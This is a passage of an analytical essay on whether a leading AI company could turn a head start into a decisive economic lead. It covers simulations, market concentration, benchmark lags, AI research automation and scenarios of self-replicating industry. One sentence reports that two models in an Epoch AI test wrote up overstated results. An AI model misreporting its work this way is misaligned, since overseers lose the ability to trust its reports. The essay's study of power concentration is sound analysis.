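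How far an explosion would go is even less certain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a median r of 1.2, after some allowance for scarce computing power. They estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These odds include cases where progress slows from the start, because automation brings a large initial speed-up whatever r is. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

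### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma had no better way to choose among such estimates than to try many combinations. He ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges in the table above, 500 times for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run covered twenty years. The results, in per cent of runs, were:

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
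|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Quickly | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Quickly | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The lead fades in about 20% of runs however long the head start is, as expected from the stability test, which does not depend on it. A longer head start mainly raises the share of runs that reach a 100-fold income gap within the twenty years.

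A 100-fold gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Sytsma treats 100-fold as a convenient marker and reports similar patterns for other thresholds. A country as large as the United States would need a smaller gain to produce half of world output. Starting from a quarter, it would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's. A company with Anthropic's revenue would need to grow about 1,500-fold relative to the rest of the world to reach the same share.

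Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold mark, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove only two. The flywheel is rarely the driver partly because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware, and the outcome then depends on the leader's ability to buy more chips. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold mark of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The slower routes give the follower more time to respond, and in Sytsma's simulations the follower's responses also work better against them.

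### How much of this comes from the assumptions?

The 96% figure is weak evidence of how likely self-improving AI is. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the runs. Since λz is always negative, a positive λx makes λxλz negative, and the lead cannot pass the test for fading. The chosen range therefore guaranteed that those runs would diverge.

About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that λx is positive should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in just under a quarter of cases instead of half.

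The choice of β and ρ also favours divergence. Their product averages 0.25, while λxλz averages only about 0.03 when λx is negative. By the simple test, about 86% of the draws without self-improving AI would diverge. In the simulations fewer than half did, most likely because hardware shortages interrupted the loop between use and improvement. The result that early leads usually grow depends heavily on β and ρ, which nobody has measured.

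The upper limit for λx rests on several guesses. Sytsma took from Eth and Davidson that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logs, and that automation might make this about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of the gain would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of that would stay with the leader, which gives roughly 0.5. This is how much faster the leader's technology improves, so it would add 0.5 to the log technology gap each year. The model instead multiplies the gap by 0.5 to get each year's increase, so the leader's extra speed rises as the gap widens. Adding 0.5 a year for twenty years would make the leader's technology about 22,000 times as good as the follower's. Multiplying turns an initial lead of 10% into a ratio with more than 900 digits over the same period. A run with λx this high passes 100-fold either way, but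 the curves beyond that point have no economic meaning.

Many of the growing leads are also small. In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep widening if nothing changed. But a follower can change a great deal in twenty years, and a 30% lead leaves it with most of the leader's resources.

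The model also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, and that one unit of AI does one to 16 times as much work as a person. When Sytsma relaxes the assumption of perfect replacement, a deployment gap has less effect on income as long as human work remains important. Divergence is still possible, but its speed depends on how many tasks still need people. Disagreement about the same question separates Davidson's growth forecasts from those of most economists.

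Finally, the equations are linear, so copying closes the same fraction of a gap whether the leader is 10% ahead or a hundred times ahead. A real follower would have much more to gain from copying when far behind, but might also find the leader's technology harder to understand, as Bostrom suspected. Sytsma notes that if catching up gets faster as the gap grows, the lead would level off at a large but finite size.

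## Is AI development a winner-take-all contest today?

At the end of 2026, AI development did not look like a winner-take-all contest, where nearly all the reward goes to whoever comes first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together at the top of the public rankings, and models that anyone can download were a few months behind. In Sytsma's model, a lead lasts only if the follower is slow to catch up, and followers in the AI industry have so far caught up quickly. AI that does AI research could change this, particularly if its owner keeps it private.

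### Why there might be only one winner

Developing a frontier model costs the same whether it attracts one customer or a billion. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on development. A company with 100 million customers needs $100 a year from each to cover that cost, while one with 10 million needs $1,000. The larger company can therefore charge less and attract still more customers. Every answer uses some electricity and chip time, but serving an extra customer costs far less than developing a second model.

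In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) conclude that economies of scale may push the market towards greater concentration. They also find economies of scope, because a company can adapt one general model for lawyers, programmers and doctors instead of building a separate model for each. One of their main concerns is that the market could tip, which happens when a modest lead grows until nearly everyone buys from the same supplier. They add that if AI could do every kind of work, the market for these models would be the entire economy.

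Customers can also help a company improve its product. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which is harder for a developer whose models run on other people's computers. This feedback loop is the development flywheel in Sytsma's model.

Revenue also pays for more computing power. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year.

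### Why the market is still crowded

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market and its GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on which of two answers users judge to be better. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

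Passing the original GPT-4 was easier than passing OpenAI, which had released seven updates in the meantime and was still in first place. But its lead had become thin. On this leaderboard, a model that is Δ points ahead of another wins a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so it would beat Google's about 55% of the time. It was 154 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which it would beat about 71% of the time. OpenAI had improved considerably in twenty months, but its rivals had improved even more. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals at that point. Two years later, Anthropic's run-rate revenue is about 60% higher than OpenAI's.

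Developers behind the leader benefit from published research, from hiring the leader's staff and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Customers can also switch easily, since businesses that use a model over the internet can often send the same request to a competitor. When products are close substitutes, sellers may undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in 2024.

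Prices that low leave no money to develop the next model. Companies then depend on investors or on profits from another business, and the weaker ones may drop out when that funding stops. Fierce competition could therefore lead to a monopoly later, even though it prevents one now.

The leader, Anthropic, also depends on suppliers that compete with it. Google and Amazon both sell it computing power and develop their own frontier models. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Part of what Anthropic pays for computing therefore helps to finance its competitors, and it cannot easily use its revenue to shut out rivals whose data centres it needs.

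*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the same period, the quality-adjusted price per token, the small unit of text in which companies charge for AI, fell by nearly 80%, or about half each year. The cost of a whole task may still rise, because AI agents use many more tokens than chatbots do.

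The OECD also counts how many developers offer the best available performance at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically keeps such a position for only a few months. A cheap model of modest ability can qualify, so the eight developers can't necessarily all match the best model.

Competition is weaker among the suppliers of chips and cloud computing. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The OECD expects the risks from this concentration to grow. If a monopoly in AI develops, it might therefore belong to whoever controls the chips and data centres.

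### What changes if second place still pays

Some models of AI development assume that only the first project matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

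If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each of the others receives 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. In a disaster, everyone receives 0, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, and could then expect about s − Δ. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

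s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader also wants to avoid a disaster, so it chooses the highest level of safety that satisfies this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and e equal to 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use e for hostility, but a market that rewards the runner-up has the same effect in the equation as lower hostility. If second place is worth half as much as first, e is 0.5 and the risk falls to 60%. If it is worth at least 80% as much, the leader can take every precaution without being overtaken. They also find that the danger can increase with additional teams and, more surprisingly, increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

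OpenAI currently earns less than Anthropic but still takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Such revenue helps a follower keep competing, which makes it harder for the leader to outgrow everyone else. In a winner-take-all contest, a company that had fallen far behind would have little reason to continue.

But companies may be competing for a future prize rather than for today's sales. Korinek and Vipra observe that an established leader could earn enormous rewards if AI eventually transforms the economy, and that this prospect helps explain why companies race. A company that expects only one winner may therefore take the risks described in the model even while second place is profitable.

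### How close are the leading companies?

The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by their combined results on several tests. Its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put a Google model first on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. By 18 November, Google had lost first place. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

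Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on another Artificial Analysis index on 3 December. Changes in the lead partly reflect when companies choose to release their models. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard, so a company in second place may already have a better model almost ready.

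A mathematical result also suggests that the gap between leading AI developers is small. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

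Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs on the same day, so it is unlikely that either company was years ahead in this kind of mathematics. One could still have led by weeks or months, because the release dates do not show when each company found its proof. Either could have held its proof back for weeks, and Anthropic's announcement might have prompted OpenAI to publish.

Gaps this short are near the low end of the range Bostrom found in superpower contests, so by his reasoning they would matter most in a fast takeoff.

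### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit how long a leader can charge for an ability that nobody else offers. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, any company with enough chips can run it and sell access.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag of the best open-weight model shrinks whenever a good new one appears and then grows by a day each day until the next.

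Averages are therefore more informative. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores over that period was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. It finds a lag of about 4.4 months, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that difference continued, the gap would close.

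Other tests show a longer lag. Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so the private tests may better show how the models handle unfamiliar work.

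The lag has varied but has not grown steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it appeared in July 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. SemiAnalysis, which used a different set of tests, found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. None of these measures suggests that the best closed models have pulled away permanently.

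### Is AI starting to improve itself faster than rivals can copy it?

The history of GPT-4 comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI now does much of it, a company with better AI might improve faster than its rivals and stay ahead.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this work, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight new research problems covered subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The agent was the same in every run so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

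Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the benchmark. If a person needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

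The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled steadily about every 14.6 months. The recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result, rather than in how good their best results are.

The problems in TasteVal were also easier to check than much real research, because each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

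None of the 540 classified submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so the test is not evidence that people were more original on these problems, and it is only weak evidence about major inventions.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task, and both had prior information about the human method.

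Models also remain weaker at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals were similar in broad direction but fell far short of matching the specific approaches. Agreement with people is an imperfect measure, because a model could have a good idea that no one else had thought of.

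Together, these results suggest that AI already makes some experiments much more efficient but does not yet replace the people who come up with new methods. The results cover models from the summer and autumn of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Automated research helps one company pull ahead only if the others lack equally good AI. Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so other companies can use it for research too, and rivals have their own models. A company can gain an advantage by using a new model internally before releasing it. If the recent trend in TasteVal applied to frontier research, three months of exclusive use would make a company's experiments about twice as efficient as those of a rival relying on public models. The advantage would last only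 until the rival gained access to an equally good model, unless the company had used its head start to develop something better.

### Ideas and computing power

A company's ability to stay ahead also depends on whether progress comes mainly from computing power, which is expensive, or from ideas, which others can copy. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the best in the world at the time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. A reply to backslashN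 (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the largest Claude models may have needed more than 10^26 operations.

Many companies can afford a training run of that size. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40% of that speed and costs $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $170 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. Much of the rest goes to experiments and running models for customers.

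The price of one training run therefore doesn't keep most competitors away from the frontier. They also need to learn how to use the chips well, which takes many experiments. Even so, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower that learns the leader's methods can skip many of those experiments, so an advantage in ideas is easier to lose than one in data centres.

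Some ideas are worth more to a company with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A smaller rival that copied such a method would gain much less from it. Davidson raises the point when discussing how quickly AI could improve itself, but it also means that companies won't necessarily be equally competitive just because they can easily copy each other's ideas.

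### What public rankings miss

Rankings of released models do not show how far ahead a company is internally. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored considerably higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI also disclosed an unreleased model from November.

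Release dates can misstate the gap between two AI companies if one waits longer than the other to release finished models. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the leader is three months further ahead than the dates suggest. If both wait equally long, the dates give the right gap, even though the public sees only older models. Rankings of public models could overstate the lead if the second-place company waits longer.

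Independent inspectors can learn more, but they cannot always publish it. The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed this evidence, saying it could help other AI developers. The company evidently believes it knows things its rivals do not, but outsiders cannot judge how valuable that knowledge is.

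OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own private code, so they are a poor basis for comparing it with Anthropic but more useful for judging its own speed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

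A rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader can therefore fall further behind in capability. On this measure, trailing OpenAI by three months at the new pace would be equivalent to trailing it by 21 months at the old pace. How much that matters for research or sales is uncertain, because a given fall in loss may not bring an equal gain in useful abilities.

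## Could one company turn better software into more than half of the world's industry?

A company that is three months ahead in AI loses its lead when a rival releases an equally good model. Factories and power plants are much harder to copy than software, so a company that wanted a lasting lead would try to use its better AI to build them while it was still ahead. At the end of his essay for Forethought, Davidson describes how this might happen.

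In his scenario, one company automates AI research before anyone else, and its software improves so fast that its rivals fall far behind. It then buys most of the world's AI chips, because its demonstrations attract more investment and its algorithms get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. For some months or years it has a monopoly on frontier AI and controls nearly all of the world's useful cognitive work. Nobody has such a monopoly in late 2026.

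The company also needs more physical capital, meaning factories, machines, buildings and power plants, than everyone else combined. It has to acquire this capital before a second company automates AI research and gathers a similar number of chips. Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company spending $1 trillion a year would acquire only 0.25% of that amount annually, so it cannot reach a majority through purchases alone and has to build industry that builds more industry.

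Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and its monopoly lasts another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. The result depends heavily on how fast the capital doubles:

| Starting capital | Doublings needed to reach $400 trillion | Time if it doubles monthly | Every six months | Every year |
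|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 10.6 months | 5.3 years | 10.6 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 months | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5.3 months | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |

A company that starts with ten times as much capital needs only 3.3 fewer doublings to reach the same size, while cutting the doubling time from a year to a month makes the whole process twelve times as fast.

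The table assumes that nobody else grows. If the company's capital doubles every a years and everyone else's doubles every b years, a company that starts n doublings behind catches up after

t = n / (1/a − 1/b)

years. Take a company that starts with $1 trillion and doubles every year. If the others double every thirty years, as countries have lately done, the company needs 8.9 years instead of 8.6. If they adopt enough automation to double every two years, it needs 17. If they also double every year, it never catches up. A company that doubles monthly would barely notice such competition, since rivals that double every year delay it by less than a month.

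The $400 trillion target is rough. It comes from a footnote in the Forethought essay, which multiplies world output of about $100 trillion by four, a typical ratio of capital to output. World output is now about $125 trillion, so the same ratio gives $500 trillion, and nine doublings would only just be enough. But much of the world's capital is houses, shops and offices, which cannot make machines. If only $100 trillion of it were useful for industrial growth, the company could overtake everyone else's industry after 6.6 doublings, though it would still produce less than half of the world's total output.

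### How long would industry take to double?

In his essay, Davidson thought monthly doubling was unlikely because he expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. The estimate comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which he and Rose Hadshar wrote and describe as a rough research note. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. The factories would reproduce the whole system together, so no single robot would have to be able to copy itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another the machines that wind them.

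Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial expansion to be slower than a software intelligence explosion. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

They estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "bn" for both figures, but its authors evidently mean trillions, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the American economy.) If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, replacing the original capital would take

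5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If each new factory started producing immediately, growth would compound and the stock would double in about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect good AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and the need to build complex factories quickly to lengthen it. Overall, they estimate a year or less. The two inputs are measured, but comparing them is imprecise because manufacturers also make food and medicines, which do not add to industrial capital, and depend on mines and power stations that the $5.4 trillion leaves out.

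Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a highly productive person could do the work of six manual workers, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But today's price is based on spreading the cost of the manufacturer's factory over many years. If a factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of the usual ten, it adds ten times as much to the price of each robot. A five-month doubling time would also require new factories within weeks. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back down to about one. The note is not entirely consistent, since the same appendix ends with a suggested doubling time of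 "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also covers the mines and power stations. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started from official tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He added the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He then assumed that robots and computers replaced all workers, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

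With plants running around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, output doubles in about eleven months. Costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays raise the doubling time to 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, it rises to about 2.2 years. Robots are a small part of the cost. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery together account for more than a third.

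Those figures assume present-day production methods. In the third part of the series, Binder considers an automated economy that can use others. It has no offices, runs every plant more like the best ones and builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Because robot labour is cheap, it also uses older methods that need more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Output then doubles every four to eight months, and Binder doubts that any existing or historical methods could make it grow much faster. Even doubling every four months, a company that started with $1 trillion would need almost three years to reach $400 trillion.

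All these estimates assume that machines can do every task, but Jones expects the tasks that still need people to delay the large gains. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Davidson's company has to grow 400-fold, so it would need twenty times its original workforce unless it automated the remaining tasks as it grew.

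### Could better AI make it double faster?

Production usually gets cheaper as an industry gains experience. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is three for the economy as a whole and between one and ten for most industries, but only 0.2 for computer chips. For robots, they expect one to five. Halving the cost of a robot also halves the time it takes to double the number of robots, because the same factories can then make twice as many.

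Suppose the doubling time starts at T and halves after every m doublings. The time needed for n doublings is then

t = T × (m / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−n/m))

Without learning, a company that starts with $1 trillion and doubles in size every year would reach $400 trillion in 8.6 years. If learning also doubles its growth rate after every m doublings in size, it would take 5.0 years if m is 5, 3.7 years if m is 3 and 1.4 years if m is 1.

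The lower figures are probably too optimistic for industry as a whole. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so production could double many times and costs could fall a long way. But the world already has vast experience with steel and concrete, and a company that built as much as everyone else put together would roughly double that experience only once. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of capital that improves slowly could hold back the rest.

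To judge how short the doubling time could become, they looked at animals and concluded that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. The comparison shows that complex, moving things can reproduce that quickly, but rats find their food ready-made, while a robot economy has to mine its own metals and build its own power plants.

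Davidson has since become somewhat more open to the company scenario. In a correction to his Forethought essay, he writes that the relevant AI is the one that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, rather than the first AGI. He originally reasoned that once others also had AGI, their larger stock of capital would let them produce more, learn more from production and soon have better technology. But if the company's AI is still much smarter by then, the company may learn more from each robot it builds. It would also have had more time to experiment with robots, and could apply lessons from one generation of machines to the next.

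In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson thought the most plausible version was a company with a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double every month at first and then faster, though he would still bet against it. By the formula above, the company would reach $400 trillion in 5.6 months if m is 5 and in 4.0 months if m is 3. Both times fit within the six-month lead, provided that the first doubling really takes only a month.

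### Kokotajlo's route through trade

Kokotajlo suggests that a company with excellent AI and few factories could acquire its first trillion dollars' worth of industry through trade. The company would sell profitable products and services, and use the cash to buy raw materials and hire people for physical work. It would use these materials and workers to build new kinds of machines that could increasingly reproduce without outside help. Once this industry was large enough, the company would outgrow everyone else and no longer need their money.

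The company would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second-best, which would still be better than anything its competitors offered. Its customers and suppliers could get rich, but they could not buy equally good technology.

Today's revenue would pay for this only very slowly. Anthropic would need almost fifteen years to save $1 trillion from the sales reported in Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, even if it had no costs. A company with a monopoly on much better AI could charge far more and borrow more easily.

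Suppliers could charge the company more because it would need them so badly. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors bid against each other for machinery and construction workers early in an industrial explosion. Machinery makes up only about 1.1% of American output, and its share would have to increase sixteenfold in the fastest-growing economy he considers. A $1 trillion order for machines would exceed what the entire American machinery industry makes in a year.

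Higher prices alone would not ruin the plan. If machines cost twice as much, $1 trillion buys only half as many, and the company needs one extra doubling. Suppliers that ask for a share of the new industry are a greater threat. Suppose the company keeps a fraction c of the new industry and its partners keep the rest. To own more than everyone else, including its partners, it has to build a total of more than

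$400 trillion / (2c − 1)

If the company keeps three-quarters of what it builds, it has to build $800 trillion, which takes one more doubling. If it keeps 60%, that rises to $2,000 trillion. If it keeps only half, it can never own more than everyone else, however fast the industry grows. It might offer its partners a share of the profits but no control, though partners with something irreplaceable could refuse. Davidson points out that a supplier such as ASML could wait six months and sell to the follower instead.

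### Construction, energy and permits

Even with willing suppliers, new factories take time to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is close to the best current practice, and most factories take one to two years. Builders install parts throughout a project, so in a six-month project the average part sits idle for about three months before it becomes productive.

Binder uses a simple model to show why such delays matter more when growth is fast. If each dollar of working capital produces r dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes τ years to start working, the stock grows at a rate g that satisfies

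g = r × e^(−gτ)

If factories take three months to build, doubling the capital stock every year requires an r of about 0.8, compared with roughly 0.5 in American manufacturing. Doubling it every month requires an r of about 67, which means every dollar of working capital would have to produce a dollar's worth of new equipment every five and a half days. The requirement is so high partly because the stock would double three times while a factory was being built, so the factory's share of the stock when it opened would be only an eighth of what it would have been when construction began.

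A company that wants to double in size every month therefore has to build factories much faster, as well as produce more. Robot crews could work all night and assemble factories from prefabricated parts. But concrete and furnace linings still need time to cure, and new chip factories need time before most of their chips work.

Energy is another obstacle. A company that owned as much industry as the rest of the world would need about as much energy as the rest of the world, unless its machines were far more efficient. In the second part of his series, Binder simulates how the present American economy would change after full automation. Machinery production doubles within months, but energy production cannot double in the first two years, even if the economy invests everything it can without lowering living standards. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling of energy production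 takes about four years, and the next takes roughly half as long. Energy production grows slowly because the sector is already large and power plants need a lot of capital.

These results come from a model of a whole country whose industries all cooperate. A single company would have to add as much energy as the whole world now uses within months. Fossil fuels would not get it far, since Binder finds that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil. Solar power with batteries would avoid this problem, but in his model it lengthens the doubling time from eleven months to about eighteen.

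Permits could delay factories and power plants. Binder's faster estimates assume that regulation causes no delay. A company could apply for many sites in advance or build in places with few rules, and Binder expects projects to move to another state or country if one refuses. But a company that plans to grow 400-fold would have to seek approval for an enormous amount of land and power, and its applications would reveal the plan to any government that wanted to stop it.

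Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI might avoid most of these obstacles by working out the theory of microscopic machines, testing designs in thousands of hired laboratories and building working versions in less than three months. He puts the probability of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5%. Nobody has built such machines, so these figures are personal judgements. They matter because, with current methods, the company would almost certainly run out of time.

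### How much do AI companies spend on physical capital today?

The largest technology companies already spend sums close to those in Davidson's scenario. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists their expected capital spending in 2026:

| Company | Expected capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
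| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

Amazon alone will spend almost as much this year as the $250 billion in Davidson's more modest version. All five together will spend about 0.2% of the $400 trillion that the company would have to overtake.

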